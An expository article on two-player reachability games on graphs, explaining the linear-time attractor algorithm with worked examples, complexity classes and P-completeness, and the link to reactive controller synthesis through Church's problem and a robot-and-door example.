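# Two-player reachability games on graphs and reactive synthesis: which variants take polynomial time and which are EXPTIME-complete

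## What is a reachability game, and what counts as solving it efficiently?

A reachability game is a two-player game on a directed graph, which is a set of vertices connected by one-way edges. Each vertex belongs to one of the players. A token sits on one vertex, and the player who owns that vertex chooses an edge leaving it and moves the token along that edge. One player, Reach, tries to bring the token into a target, and the other, Avoid, tries to keep it out forever. Brihaye, Goeminne and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability Games and Friends*, describe reaching a target as arguably the most basic objective in the theory of games on graphs.

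These games come up in automata theory, logic, and the checking and automatic construction of software. Bruyère (2017), in *Computer aided synthesis*, gives the example of an autopilot, which controls a plane's speed but not the weather. If the autopilot is one player and the weather is the other, a controller that works in any weather is a winning strategy.

How hard it is to find the winner depends on how the game is described and what the players can see. If the graph is written out vertex by vertex, an algorithm can find the winner in time proportional to the graph's size. If a short set of rules describes the graph instead, or if a player cannot see the whole state, there may be no polynomial-time algorithm, and for some variants this has been proved.

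### An arena with seven vertices

An arena consists of a finite set V of vertices, each owned by either Reach or Avoid, and a set E of directed edges between vertices. Every vertex must have at least one outgoing edge, so the token never gets stuck. A reachability game consists of an arena and a target set T of vertices.

Here is a small one. It has seven vertices and thirteen edges, and the target is the single vertex t.

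| Vertex | Owner | Edges lead to |
|---|---|---|
| a | Reach | b, d |
| b | Avoid | c, t |
| c | Reach | t, d |
| d | Avoid | a, f |
| e | Reach | d, f |
| f | Avoid | d, e |
| t | either (only one move) | t |

A play is the infinite sequence of vertices the token visits. Reach wins the play if it contains a vertex in T, and Avoid wins otherwise. The loop at t is there only to make the play infinite, since Reach has already won when the token first arrives at t.

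If the token starts on d, Reach loses even though the path d→a→b→t leads to t. Avoid owns d and f, so it can play d→f and then f→e. Reach moves at e, but both edges from e lead back, one to d and one to f. The only edge that leaves the group d, e, f is d→a, which Avoid never has to take, so Avoid can keep the token circling forever. If Reach owned every vertex, the path would be enough for Reach to win, and solving the game would be ordinary graph search.

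Starting from a, things go the other way. Reach plays a→b. Avoid must now choose between b→t, which loses at once, and b→c, after which Reach plays c→t. Reach gets to t in two moves or three, whatever Avoid does. (Reach can still throw the game away by playing a→d. To win from a vertex means to have a way of winning from it.)

A path needs only one good sequence of edges, but in a game Reach must have a move such that, for every reply by Avoid, Reach has a further move, and so on. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) calls its players Eve and Adam because the initials suggest the logical symbols ∃ ("there exists") and ∀ ("for all").

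### Strategies and winning regions

A strategy for a player assigns an outgoing edge to every finite history of the token that ends on one of that player's vertices. A play is consistent with the strategy if the player always makes the moves it prescribes. The strategy is winning from a vertex v if the player wins every play that starts at v and is consistent with it. It must therefore work however the opponent plays, even if the opponent knows the strategy in advance.

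The winning region of a player is the set of vertices from which that player has a winning strategy. In the seven-vertex arena, Reach's winning region is {a, b, c, t} and Avoid's is {d, e, f}. A player can own a vertex and still lose from it, as Avoid does at b and Reach does at e.

The two regions never overlap. If both players had a winning strategy from v, playing these strategies against each other would produce a play that both visits T and never visits it. The regions also always cover the whole arena, which is less obvious because some games have no winning strategy for either player. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every fixed choice loses to some other choice. A game is called determined if one of the two players always has a winning strategy. Martin's theorem, which Bruyère recalls, shows that a very broad class of turn-based games in which both players see everything is determined,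 and reachability games are among the simplest in this class.

The game is also zero-sum. Every play either visits T or does not, so one player wins exactly when the other loses. For Avoid, it is a safety game, in which the aim is never to enter a bad set, here T. Any algorithm that solves reachability games therefore also solves safety games, with the players' names exchanged.

A strategy may depend on the entire history, so even the seven-vertex example has infinitely many strategies. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current vertex. In the example, Reach has eight of these, from two choices at each of a, c and e, and Avoid also has eight. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a player who can win a reachability game from some vertex can win it from there with a memoryless strategy. For Reach, one such strategy is a→b and c→t, with either edge at e. For Avoid, one is d→f, with any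 choice at b and f.

### What goes in and what comes out

The input lists the arena's vertices with their owners, its edges, the target, and a starting vertex v. The question is whether Reach wins from v. Two larger tasks are computing both winning regions and constructing a winning strategy. Write n for the number of vertices and m for the number of edges. Since every vertex has an outgoing edge, n is at most m, and the length of the list is proportional to m. Linear time means a number of steps proportional to m, and the algorithm of Bertrand and colleagues achieves it. They count steps on an idealised computer that reads any memory cell in one step. A Turing machine, the simpler model usually used in complexity theory, adds a logarithmic factor that makes no difference to anything below.

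Because memoryless strategies suffice, we can solve the game by testing each of Reach's memoryless strategies in turn. To test one, we delete the edges it does not use and check whether any infinite path from v still misses the target. If none does, the strategy wins. This method always finishes because there are finitely many strategies, but it can take far too long. Eight strategies are quick to test. If Reach owns a hundred vertices with two edges each, however, there are 2^100 strategies, and a computer testing a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

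Whether an algorithm is efficient depends on the length of its input as well as the number of steps it takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates this with factorisation. Factoring a number x by trial division takes a number of steps roughly proportional to x, but the input is the string of digits of x, so the number of steps is exponential in the length of the input. A binary numeral of 60 digits can denote a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Similarly, sixty on/off switches have 2^60 joint settings, so an algorithm that takes time linear in the size of the listed arena is impractical when the input is a page of rules about the switches.

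### The complexity classes

Complexity theorists classify decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions, by the resources the best algorithm needs on the worst input of each length n.

P, or polynomial time, is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in at most p(n) steps on inputs of size n, where p is a fixed polynomial such as n^2 or 5n^3. Theorists use P as the formal counterpart of "efficiently solvable". The match is imperfect, since n^100 is also a polynomial, but linear time is efficient in both the formal and the practical sense.

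A problem is in NP if every yes-instance has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can verify a proposed group by checking 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying all the groups.

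PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using polynomially many memory cells, with no limit on time. A typical example is deciding who wins a game in which two players, Verifier and Falsifier, take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. Verifier wins if the formula is true once all the variables are set. If the formula is "x1 or x2", and Falsifier sets x1 before Verifier sets x2, Verifier wins by making x2 true. If the formula is "(x1 or x2) and x3", and Falsifier also sets x3 last, Falsifier wins by making x3 false. An algorithm can find the winner by exploring the lines of play one at a time and keeping only the current one in memory. This takes little memory but a very long time.

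EXPTIME allows 2^(p(n)) steps for some polynomial p, and 2EXPTIME allows 2^(2^(p(n))). The number 2^(2^n) already has 309 digits when n = 10.

Each class contains the one before:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME ⊆ 2EXPTIME

NP lies inside PSPACE because an algorithm can try every possible certificate in turn, reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME because a machine with polynomially many memory cells has only exponentially many possible configurations. If it ran for longer than that, it would repeat one and never stop.

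Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A problem X reduces to a problem Y if a polynomial-time procedure turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer, so a polynomial-time algorithm for Y gives one for X. Y is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. The formula game above, for example, is PSPACE-complete. An EXPTIME-complete problem can be solved in exponential time and is at least as hard as every other problem in EXPTIME.

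### Why EXPTIME-hardness settles the matter

Hartmanis and Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem in 1965, showing that machines can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. Let TIME(t) be the class of problems solvable in a number of steps proportional to t(n) on inputs of length n. For ordinary time bounds t1 and t2, if t1(n)·log t1(n) divided by t2(n) tends to zero as n grows, then TIME(t2) contains a problem that is not in TIME(t1).

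The proof adapts Turing's diagonal argument for the halting problem. It constructs a machine D whose input is the code of some machine M, followed by padding. D simulates M on that same input and outputs the opposite of M's answer, but stops after t2(n) steps if M has not finished. If some M solved the same problem as D in time proportional to t1, then D could finish simulating M within t2(n) steps when given M's code and enough padding, because the factor log t1 covers the overhead of simulating. D and M would then disagree on this input, which is a contradiction.

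The time hierarchy theorem separates P from EXPTIME with t1 = 2^n and t2 = 4^n. The quotient t1 log t1 / t2 is n/2^n up to a constant, which tends to zero, so TIME(4^n) contains a problem outside TIME(2^n). Every polynomial eventually falls below 2^n, so P lies inside TIME(2^n). Since 4^n = 2^(2n), TIME(4^n) lies inside EXPTIME. Hence P ≠ EXPTIME. The same argument one exponential higher separates EXPTIME from 2EXPTIME.

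Let Y be any EXPTIME-hard problem. If Y had a polynomial-time algorithm, then by reduction so would every problem in EXPTIME, and P would equal EXPTIME. P and EXPTIME are known to be different, so Y has no such algorithm. This argument doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. It applies only to the worst case, so a program may still be fast on many of the instances that people care about.

A proof that a problem is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard shows only that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would make P equal to NP or to PSPACE, respectively, and nobody has ruled out either equality. Since P and EXPTIME differ, at least one of the inclusions P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME must be strict, but nobody knows which. In the post of 3 December 2026, Fortnow still believed that P ≠ NP and did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

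A hardness result that depends on a conjecture can also lose its support. Many lower bounds depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, needs time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in 2026. Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% on that news, then raised it to 96% after a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue. EXPTIME-complete games are proved to have no polynomial-time algorithm, without relying on any conjecture.

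### Variations on the model

Several changes to the basic game can each move the problem to another complexity class. Reach may have to visit several targets, return to the target infinitely often, or keep a running score above some threshold. Chance may decide the moves at some vertices. The players may move simultaneously, as in rock-paper-scissors, and then determinacy in the sense above can fail. A player may see only part of the state. The arena may be given as a compact description, or it may be infinite because the system has a stack, a clock or a counter. *Graph games with reachability objectives* (Chatterjee, 2011) classifies reachability games by the timing of the moves and by what the players can see. Even within these two distinctions, the results range from linear-time algorithms through EXPTIME-complete problems to undecidable ones.

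## How is the winner found in linear time?

The linear-time algorithm starts with the target set T and works backwards. It adds the vertices from which Reach can force the token into T in one move, then those from which Reach can do so within two moves, and stops when a round adds no new vertices. The collected vertices form Reach's winning region, and the rest form Avoid's.

### The controllable predecessor and the attractor

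For a set X of vertices, the controllable predecessor Pre(X) is the set of vertices from which Reach can make sure that the next vertex lies in X. A vertex u belongs to Pre(X) in either of two cases:

- Reach owns u and at least one edge from u leads into X;
- Avoid owns u and every edge from u leads into X.

*Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) writes the operator Pre as Cpre. In the seven-vertex arena, Pre({t}) = {c, t}, because Reach can play c→t and t has a loop. Vertex b also has an edge to t, but Avoid owns b and can play b→c, so b is not in Pre({t}). It is in Pre({c, t}), since both of its edges lead into that set.

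Now define a sequence of sets by A₀ = T and Aₖ₊₁ = T ∪ Pre(Aₖ). The set Aₖ contains the vertices from which Reach can force the token into T within k moves. Enlarging X can only enlarge Pre(X), so each Aₖ contains the one before it. As soon as one stage adds no vertex, all later stages are identical to it. Every earlier stage therefore adds at least one vertex, and if T is not empty the sequence stops growing after at most n − 1 stages. The set it ends with is the attractor of T, written A. For the example:

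A₀ = {t}, A₁ = {c, t}, A₂ = {b, c, t}, A₃ = {a, b, c, t}, A₄ = A₃

The rank of a vertex is the smallest k such that the vertex is in Aₖ, or infinity if no such k exists. So t has rank 0, c has rank 1, b has rank 2 and a has rank 3, while d, e and f have infinite rank.

The attractor A is the least fixed point of the operation that turns X into T ∪ Pre(X), meaning the smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged. It is a fixed point because its last stage adds nothing. Any fixed point X satisfies X = T ∪ Pre(X), so it contains T, which is A₀. If X contains Aₖ, then Pre(X) contains Pre(Aₖ), so X also contains T ∪ Pre(Aₖ), which is Aₖ₊₁. X therefore contains every stage, and hence all of A.

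The word "least" is needed because there can be other fixed points. The whole vertex set V is always one, since every edge leads into V. In the example, V includes d, e and f, which qualify only because they have edges to one another. Building the set from T excludes such vertices, since moving among them never brings the token closer to t.

### A counter at each Avoid vertex

Computing the stages directly from the definition is too slow, because each stage inspects all m edges and there can be n − 1 stages. A graph with a million vertices and two million edges would need about two trillion inspections if it formed one long chain, so that each stage added a single vertex.

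The linear algorithm inspects only edges that end at a vertex it has just added to the attractor. If such an edge starts at a Reach vertex, that vertex joins the attractor at once. An Avoid vertex joins only when all its edges lead into the attractor. Rechecking all of them each time would repeat work, so the algorithm keeps a counter at each Avoid vertex of the edges not yet found to lead there, and adds the vertex when the counter reaches zero. The version below follows Bertrand and colleagues, except that its counters run down instead of up.

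```
for every vertex v:
    rank[v] := infinity
    if Avoid owns v:
        count[v] := number of edges leaving v
for every vertex v in T:
    rank[v] := 0
    add v to the queue

while the queue is not empty:
    remove the first vertex v from the queue
    for every edge u -> v with rank[u] = infinity:
        if Avoid owns u:
            count[u] := count[u] - 1
        if Reach owns u, or count[u] = 0:
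            rank[u] := rank[v] + 1
            if Reach owns u: move[u] := v
            add u to the queue
```

The algorithm needs a list of the edges that enter each vertex. If the input lists only the edges that leave, one pass over all edges builds the other list and sets the counters, in time proportional to n + m. In the main loop, a vertex enters the queue only when its rank changes from infinity to a number, which happens at most once. The algorithm inspects an edge u→v only when it removes v from the queue, so it inspects each edge at most once, and each inspection takes a constant number of steps. The total time is proportional to n + m, and hence to m, since n is at most m. The algorithm also uses memory proportional to m.

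The computed ranks are correct because vertices leave the queue in order of rank, as in breadth-first search. A Reach vertex gets its rank from the first of its successors to leave the queue, which has the lowest rank among them. An Avoid vertex gets its rank when its counter reaches zero, which happens when the last of its successors leaves the queue, and that successor has the highest rank. This agrees with the definition by stages, where a Reach vertex enters one stage after its earliest successor and an Avoid vertex enters one stage after its latest.

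Here is the whole run on the seven-vertex arena:

| Vertex removed | Edges inspected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| t | b→t, c→t, t→t | counter at b falls from 2 to 1; c gets rank 1 |
| c | b→c | counter at b falls to 0; b gets rank 2 |
| b | a→b | a gets rank 3 |
| a | d→a | counter at d falls from 2 to 1 |

The queue is now empty. The counter at d stays at 1 because Avoid can escape along the edge d→f. The main loop has inspected six of the thirteen edges, and the other seven end at d, e or f. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) shows in a lemma that computing an attractor takes work proportional to the number of edges that lead into it from outside the target. Here there are five such edges, and the sixth edge inspected is the loop at t. An algorithm that repeatedly computes an attractor, deletes it and continues on the remaining arena can therefore stay linear overall, because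 it spends time only on edges that it then deletes.

### Why one player always wins

The stages so far show only that Reach can win from the vertices in the attractor A. To prove that Avoid wins from every other vertex, let U be the set of vertices outside A.

Suppose the token is on a vertex in A with rank k ≥ 1. If Reach owns the vertex, Reach takes the edge that the algorithm recorded, which leads to a vertex of rank k − 1. If Avoid owns the vertex, every edge leads to a vertex of rank k − 1 or less. Each move therefore lowers the rank by at least one, so the token reaches T after at most k moves.

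Suppose instead that the token is on a vertex in U. If Reach owns the vertex, none of its edges leads into A, because otherwise the vertex would itself be in A. If Avoid owns it, at least one edge leads to a vertex in U, because otherwise all its edges would lead into A and the vertex would again be in A. Avoid always takes an edge that stays in U, so the token never leaves U. Since T lies inside A, the token never enters T.

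Every vertex is in A or in U, so one of the players has a winning strategy from each vertex. This proves determinacy for reachability games without Martin's theorem, and the proof also constructs the strategies. Both are memoryless, and each player can use a single strategy from every vertex in their winning region. The exercise sheet *Games and controller synthesis* (2021) uses the term "trap" for a set like U, which Reach cannot leave and in which Avoid always has a move that stays inside.

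Avoid may take any edge that stays in U and may change its choice from one visit to the next. Reach must stay in its winning region and also make progress toward the target, which the rank measures. If we add an edge c→b to the seven-vertex arena, for example, all the ranks stay the same and b is in Reach's winning region. But if Reach always plays c→b and Avoid always answers b→c, the token moves back and forth between the two vertices forever and Avoid wins.

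The two strategies also work on infinite arenas, but the sets Aₖ may not contain every vertex from which Reach wins. Imagine an Avoid vertex u with infinitely many edges, where the first leads to a chain of one vertex that ends at t, the next to a chain of two, and so on. Reach wins from u because every chain ends at t. But Avoid can delay reaching t for any finite number of steps, so u belongs to none of the sets Aₖ and joins only in a stage after all of them. Bertrand and colleagues number the stages with ordinals, which continue past the finite numbers, and memoryless determinacy still holds. If every vertex has finitely many edges, the sets Aₖ suffice even on an infinite arena.

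### Safety games come free

In a safety game, the controller plays Avoid, the environment plays Reach, and T is the set of dangerous states that the controller must keep a machine out of. One run of the attractor algorithm finds the states from which the environment can force the machine into T. The controller wins from every other state by choosing any move that stays outside this set.

The same computation can also start with all the safe vertices and repeatedly delete those from which Avoid cannot keep the next vertex in the remaining set. Let Pre′(Y) be the set of vertices from which Avoid can make sure that the next vertex is in Y. A vertex is outside Pre(X) exactly when it is in Pre′(V \ X). For a vertex of Reach, both conditions mean that all its edges lead outside X, and for a vertex of Avoid, both mean that at least one edge does. Taking complements therefore turns the operation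 T ∪ Pre(X) into (V \ T) ∩ Pre′(Y), with Y = V \ X, and its least fixed point into the greatest fixed point of the new operation.

In the example, the set starts as {a, b, c, d, e, f}. The first step removes c, because Reach can move from there to t. The next two steps remove b and then a, leaving {d, e, f}, which no longer changes. Tools for very large arenas apply these operators to sets stored as logical formulas, without listing the vertices.

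### Shortest forced wins and costs

The rank of a vertex is the number of moves the game lasts from there if Reach tries to finish as soon as possible and Avoid delays as long as possible. Reach can finish from rank k within k moves, as shown above. Avoid can make the game last k moves because an Avoid vertex of rank k has an edge to a vertex of rank k − 1, and no edge from a Reach vertex of rank k leads to a rank below k − 1. From a, which has rank 3, the longest defence goes through c. Since no finite rank exceeds n − 1, Reach can force a win within n − 1 moves if it can force one at all.

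Now suppose that each edge has a nonnegative weight. Reach wants to get to the target with the smallest total weight, and Avoid wants to make that total as large as possible or keep Reach from the target altogether. The value of a vertex is the smallest total that Reach can guarantee not to exceed, or infinity if the vertex is outside the attractor. If Reach owns every vertex, this is the ordinary shortest-path problem, which Dijkstra's algorithm solves by settling vertices in order of distance from the target. Bertrand and colleagues present a two-player extension of the algorithm, which they credit to Khachiyan and coauthors.

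The extension changes the attractor algorithm in two places. A priority queue, which always releases the vertex with the lowest provisional value, replaces the plain queue. A vertex also has to combine edge costs with the values of its successors:

- When the algorithm settles a successor v of a Reach vertex u, it compares the cost of u→v plus the value of v with the best offer so far and keeps the smaller. The value of u becomes final when u leaves the queue.
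- An Avoid vertex enters the queue only when its counter reaches zero, and its value is then the largest of its offers.

Suppose the edge b→t costs 5, c→t costs 2, and every other edge in the arena costs 1. The algorithm settles t at 0 and c at 2. From b, reaching t costs 5 directly and 1 + 2 = 3 through c, so Avoid's best move is now the direct edge, which ends the game sooner but costs Reach more. The value of b is therefore 5, and the value of a is 1 + 5 = 6. If Reach also had an edge a→t costing 10, the algorithm would first record 10 for a and then replace it with 6 after settling b.

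Settling the vertex with the lowest value first is safe because edge weights are not negative. When a Reach vertex leaves the queue with value x, every unsettled vertex has a value of at least x, so a detour through one of them cannot give a lower total. With a Fibonacci heap as the priority queue, the method takes time proportional to m + n log n, however large the weights are, as long as adding two of them counts as one step. Deciding whether Reach can make the total equal a given number written in binary is a much harder problem.

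The argument fails when costs can be negative, and Reach may then need memory. Bertrand and colleagues give an example with a Reach vertex p, an Avoid vertex q and a target. From p, Reach can move to the target at cost 0 or to q at cost −1. From q, Avoid can return to p at cost 0 or move to the target at cost −50. A memoryless Reach either goes straight to the target, for a total of 0, or always moves to q, and then Avoid can return the token forever. But Reach can move to q fifty times and then go to the target, which requires counting the visits to p. If Avoid sends the token back every time, the total is −50, and if Avoid ever moves to the target, the total is lower still.

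For games with arbitrary whole-number costs, *To Reach or not to Reach?* (2014) gives an algorithm that repeatedly improves its estimates of the values. Its running time grows with the numeric values of the costs, so it can be exponential in their number of digits. Bertrand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody knew of a polynomial-time algorithm for the general case.

### P-completeness and parallel computers

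Linear time leaves little room for improvement on a single processor. It is not fully known whether many processors could do much better, but reachability games are P-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems in P.

P-completeness requires a more restricted kind of reduction than before, one that uses only logarithmic space. A polynomial-time reduction could solve any problem in P itself and output a fixed yes-instance or no-instance, so nearly every problem in P would count as complete. Logarithmic space means a working memory proportional to log n, not counting the input, which the reduction can read but not change. This is enough to store a fixed number of positions in the input, but not a copy of it.

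The standard starting point is the monotone circuit value problem. A monotone circuit is an acyclic network of AND and OR gates whose inputs are the constants true and false, and the problem is to decide whether its output gate is true. This is P-hard because a circuit can imitate any polynomial-time algorithm. Each layer of gates computes the contents of the computer's memory from the contents one step earlier, and the output is the final yes or no. This would normally require NOT gates, but the circuit can avoid them by carrying the negation of every bit alongside the bit and computing the negation of an AND as the OR of the negations.

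A monotone circuit with constant inputs becomes a reachability game whose vertices are the circuit's gates and inputs. Reach owns the OR gates and Avoid owns the AND gates. Each gate has an edge to every gate or input that feeds it, and each input has a loop. The target set T consists of the true inputs, and the token starts on the output gate.

Reach wins from a gate exactly when the gate is true. This holds at the constants by the choice of T. An OR gate is true if at least one of its inputs is true, which means Reach can move to a winning vertex. An AND gate is true if all its inputs are true, which means every move by Avoid leads to a vertex where Reach wins. Because the circuit is acyclic, the claim follows for every gate by induction from the constants to the output. In the circuit (x OR y) AND z with x and z true and y false, Avoid can move from the AND gate to z, which is a target,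 or to the OR gate, from which Reach moves to x. If z is false instead, Avoid moves to z and wins.

The reduction copies the circuit gate by gate, so it needs only logarithmic space. The attractor algorithm also puts the problem in P, so reachability games are P-complete. *The canonical pairs of bounded depth Frege systems* (2019), which is about the lengths of proofs in logic, interprets circuits as games in the same way. *Undirected Cat-and-Mouse is P-complete* (2015) cites a result of Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo that the circuit problem stays P-complete when every gate has two inputs and feeds two others and all paths from the inputs to the output have the same length. Reachability games are therefore P-complete even on arenas where the only cycles are the loops at the end and each vertex has at most two outgoing edges.

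Immerman (1981), in *Number of Quantifiers Is Better Than Number of Tape Cells*, considered acyclic graphs with vertices marked "&" or "or" and asked whether one vertex is reachable from another. An "&" vertex reaches the target if all its successors do, and an "or" vertex if at least one does. Immerman stated that this problem is P-complete and described the backward marking that solves it, but left out the detailed proof of hardness. The definition extends to graphs with cycles, Immerman added, if reachability is the smallest relation that satisfies these rules, which is again the least fixed point. Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Reachability Games*, still cite this paper for P-completeness.

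Papers on games often cite a second early work for the linear-time algorithm, Beeri's *On the Membership Problem for Functional and Multivalued Dependencies in Relational Databases* (1980). This database theory paper gave a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a rule about the columns of a table follows from a given list of rules. For the simplest such rules, the problem closely resembles a game. If columns 1 and 2 together determine column 3, then column 3 joins the set of known columns once columns 1 and 2 have both joined, much as an Avoid vertex joins the attractor once all its successors have.

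The class NC contains the problems that a parallel machine with polynomially many processors can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of log n. If any P-complete problem were in NC, then all of P would be. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that NC does not contain all of P, so they expect no such algorithm for reachability games, which are P-complete.

Ordinary graph search, in which Reach owns every vertex, is in NC because processors can test all midpoints of a path at once. There is a path of length at most 2k from x to y if some midpoint z has a path of length at most k from x and another to y. Each round of tests doubles the length covered, so twenty rounds are enough for a million vertices. In a game, the token may be at many different places after k moves, depending on Avoid's replies, so there is no single midpoint to look for, and the number of possible sets of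 midpoints is exponential.

Immerman proved a limited version of this contrast. On graphs with n vertices, a logical sentence that uses only the edge relation can express "there is a path from s to d" with a number of quantifiers ("there is a vertex", "for every vertex") proportional to log n. He also showed that no fixed power of log n is enough for the game version. The proof works only for sentences that cannot refer to an ordering of the vertices, but computers always have an ordering because they store the vertices in some order. If the proof had covered ordered graphs, it would have shown that some problems in P need more memory than any fixed power of log n.

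The linear time bound is for the worst case. Processors can handle all the vertices of one stage in parallel, so the number of rounds is roughly the largest finite rank. An arena with a million vertices takes about ten rounds if Reach wins within ten moves or not at all, but about a million if the vertices form one long chain.

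## Why is building a controller the same as winning a game against its environment?

A controller receives inputs it does not choose and responds with outputs. To be correct, it must succeed whatever inputs arrive, just as Reach must win whatever Avoid does. The inputs are Avoid's moves, the outputs are Reach's moves, and a winning strategy is a correct controller. An algorithm that computes winning strategies, such as the attractor algorithm, can therefore also be used to build controllers.

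### Church's problem

The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957, asking for a method that takes a requirement on a circuit, written in logic, and either produces a circuit that meets it or determines that none exists. The circuit reads an infinite sequence of inputs X and produces an infinite sequence of outputs Y, and the requirement is a relation C(X, Y) between the two. At each step, the circuit must produce its output using only the inputs received so far.

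Büchi and Landweber gave such a method in *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies* (1967; journal article 1969). They treated the requirement as a game, a connection they credit to Robert McNaughton. At each time t, an input player picks X(t) and an output player replies with Y(t). The output player wins if the two infinite sequences satisfy C. A winning strategy for the output player is a rule A such that C(X, A(X)) holds for every X, where the output at time t depends only on the inputs up to t. This is also the definition of a solution to Church's problem, so the correspondence needs no separate proof.

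Büchi and Landweber proved that for every requirement in their logic, which can refer to moments in time and to sets of moments, one of the two players has a winning strategy that a machine with finitely many states can carry out. Before this result, one could search for a circuit by listing all finite machines and checking each one, but the search never ended if no circuit existed. The theorem guarantees that if one searches for a winning machine for the input player at the same time, one of the two searches will succeed.

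Michael Rabin published another solution in 1969, based on automata that read infinite trees. Pnueli wrote in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (2006) that trees and games were still the two main techniques.

### Why a consistent specification may have no program

Around 1981, according to Pnueli, Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson each studied how to build systems from temporal logic specifications. Both concluded that a specification can be implemented if and only if it is satisfiable, that is, if at least one sequence of inputs and outputs meets it. They derived the program from such a sequence. This works only if the environment cooperates, because the sequence fixes the inputs as well as the outputs.

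At the end of the 1980s, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner argued that a program should meet its specification in every environment, including a hostile one. One of Pnueli's examples requires a grant signal to match a request that is still to come. This requirement is satisfiable, because a sequence in which both signals are always on meets it. But a real system must set the grant before the request arrives, so Pnueli says that meeting the requirement takes clairvoyance.

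The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers. Write x1, x2, … for the inputs and y1, y2, … for the outputs:

```
satisfiable:                     ∃x1 ∃y1 ∃x2 ∃y2 …   C(X, Y)
program that sees input first:   ∀x1 ∃y1 ∀x2 ∃y2 …   C(X, Y)
program that commits first:      ∃y1 ∀x1 ∃y2 ∀x2 …   C(X, Y)
```

Requiring a good output sequence for each complete input sequence, ∀X ∃Y C(X, Y), is not enough either, because it allows y1 to depend on x2 and all later inputs.

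Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, define realizability similarly and prove that a specification is realizable exactly when the system has a winning strategy in the corresponding game. They were concerned with specifications that accidentally restrict the environment, which the implementor does not control. A safety requirement is unrealizable if the environment can make the bad thing happen by its own moves. Requirements that something good must eventually happen are harder to judge. If the environment can act without pause, even "this register eventually holds 1" is unrealizable, because the system may never get a turn. Adding a fairness condition that guarantees the system a turn may make the requirement realizable.

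Designers often know a good deal about the environment, but even knowing exactly how a deterministic environment will react doesn't always make an unrealizable specification achievable. Abadi and colleagues considered this case, and the result holds for every specification that the usual temporal logics can express. The reason is determinacy: if no single program works against all environments, then one particular environment defeats every program, including programs written with that environment in mind.

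### From a specification to a table

To turn a specification into an arena, we need positions that record whatever matters about the past. *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann, 2018) does this for the rule that every request needs a grant in the same step or the next one. Three positions are enough: nothing is pending, a request is pending, or the system has broken the rule. In each step the system turns the grant on or off, and then the environment turns the request on or off. If nothing is pending, the system may leave the grant off. If a request then arrives, the play moves to the pending position, where the system must turn the grant on or lose.

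This is a safety game, so the system plays the role of Avoid. Its winning strategy is memoryless, so it is a table with two rows, one that gives no grant when nothing is pending and one that gives a grant when a request is pending. The program keeps track of the current position and looks up the output. A strategy that needs finite memory is also a finite table, with one row for each combination of position and memory value.

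The moves alone must determine the game's positions. If the rule for updating positions leaves a choice open, the system may have to guess, and the right guess may depend on inputs that have not yet arrived. Bloem and colleagues give an example in which every sequence of inputs and outputs is acceptable, so any program would be correct, yet the system loses the game built from an update rule with such choices. Removing the choices can make the arena much larger.

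### The robot and the door

A robot has to carry a parcel through a door. In each step the environment opens or closes the door, and the robot goes or waits. The door never stays closed for three steps in a row. If the robot goes while the door is closed, it collides with the door and the task fails permanently.

The only relevant history is how many steps in a row the door has just been closed, so each step begins in position 0, 1 or 2. Two further positions, delivered and collided, end the game. No play can leave the collided position, so any play that reaches the delivered position has avoided a collision. A plain reachability objective is therefore enough to express both requirements.

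Suppose the robot sees the door before it chooses. Each step then consists of a move by the environment (Avoid) followed by a move by the robot (Reach), and the arena needs extra vertices for the points between the two moves. The last column gives the rank that the attractor algorithm computes for the target "delivered".

| Vertex | Owner | Edges lead to | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Avoid | open, closed once | 6 |
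| 1 | Avoid | open, closed twice | 4 |
| 2 | Avoid | open | 2 |
| open | Reach | delivered, 0 | 1 |
| closed once | Reach | 1, collided | 5 |
| closed twice | Reach | 2, collided | 3 |
| delivered | either | delivered | 0 |
| collided | either | collided | infinity |

The table represents the assumption about the door by omitting an edge, so from position 2 the environment can only open the door. The algorithm therefore adds "open" to the attractor first, then 2, and then "closed twice", from which the robot can wait and reach 2. Both edges from position 1 now lead into the attractor, so the algorithm adds 1, then "closed once", and then 0. Position 0 has rank 6 and each step has two moves, so the robot gets through within three steps.

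The winning strategy is to go from "open" and wait at both closed vertices, so the program is the single line "if the door is open, go; otherwise, wait." The program doesn't need to count anything, and we need the count only to prove that the robot gets through by the third step.

Now suppose the robot first chooses to go or to wait, and the environment sees this choice before setting the door. Positions 0, 1 and 2 now belong to Reach, and the vertices in between record the position and the robot's choice, such as "1, waiting".

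At "2, going" the environment has to open the door, so that vertex joins the attractor, and so does position 2. At "1, waiting" the environment can close the door, which leads to position 2, or open it, which leads back to position 0. Only the first of these moves leads into the attractor, so the counter at "1, waiting" falls from 2 to 1 and the computation stops. The robot can win from position 2, but the environment can always keep it from getting there.

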